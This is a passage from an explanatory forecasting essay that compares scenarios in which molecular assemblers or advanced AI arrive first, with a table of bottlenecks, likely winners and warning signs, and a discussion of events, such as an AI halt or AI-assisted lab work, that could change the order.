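| Order | What limits the speed | Who gains an advantage | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers first | Power, heat and debugging; a shortage of designs; then the software for AI | The first group whose factories need no outside parts, if it also has designs worth building | Moving parts made by mechanosynthesis; tools that reload themselves; government crash programmes |
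| AI first | Chips, electricity and the time that experiments take | Companies and countries with the best models and the most computing | AI doing a growing share of AI research; robots running factories and chip plants without people |
| Both together | The slowest experiments and the building of the first factories | Whoever controls both the AI and the factories, with little time for anyone else to respond | AI companies buying atom-placing laboratories; error rates falling tenfold within months; researchers ceasing to publish |

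The last row, in which assemblers and AI arrive together, is probably the most dangerous scenario because each removes the other's main limit. If assemblers came first, shortages of designs and software would slow their owner down, and if AI came first, it would have to wait for human industry.

### What could still put assemblers first

As of 2026, the evidence strongly favours AI coming first. AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, while the largest structure anyone has built by mechanosynthesis contains 18 carbon atoms.

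A long halt to AI could reverse the order. If a treaty, a war over chip plants or a collapse in investment cut AI's rate to 1 percent a year, assemblers with the same rate would have an even chance of coming first. If assemblers had Snodin's rate of 0.1 percent, AI's rate would have to fall to a hundredth of that in the invented example to make the chances even. The halt would also have to last for decades and allow work on assemblers to continue, which is hard to imagine because the same governments would probably worry about both.

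Another private laboratory could also succeed in secret, but it would have to be many steps ahead of CBN and have solved problems that CBN has barely begun to work on.

More plausibly, AI too weak to start a takeoff could be good enough to run microscopes and design tools. If it raised the rate for assemblers from 1 to 10 percent a year while the rate for AI stayed at 10 percent, the chance that assemblers come first would rise from one in eleven to one in two. Oak Ridge's software is an early example of such AI. However, the same AI would presumably speed up AI research too.

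Finally, AI could arrive first and then stall for lack of computing power. Assemblers could then build nanocomputers to supply it, and would trigger the singularity even though they came second. The acceleration at Anthropic happened on ordinary chips, which is evidence against an early stall but not against a later one.
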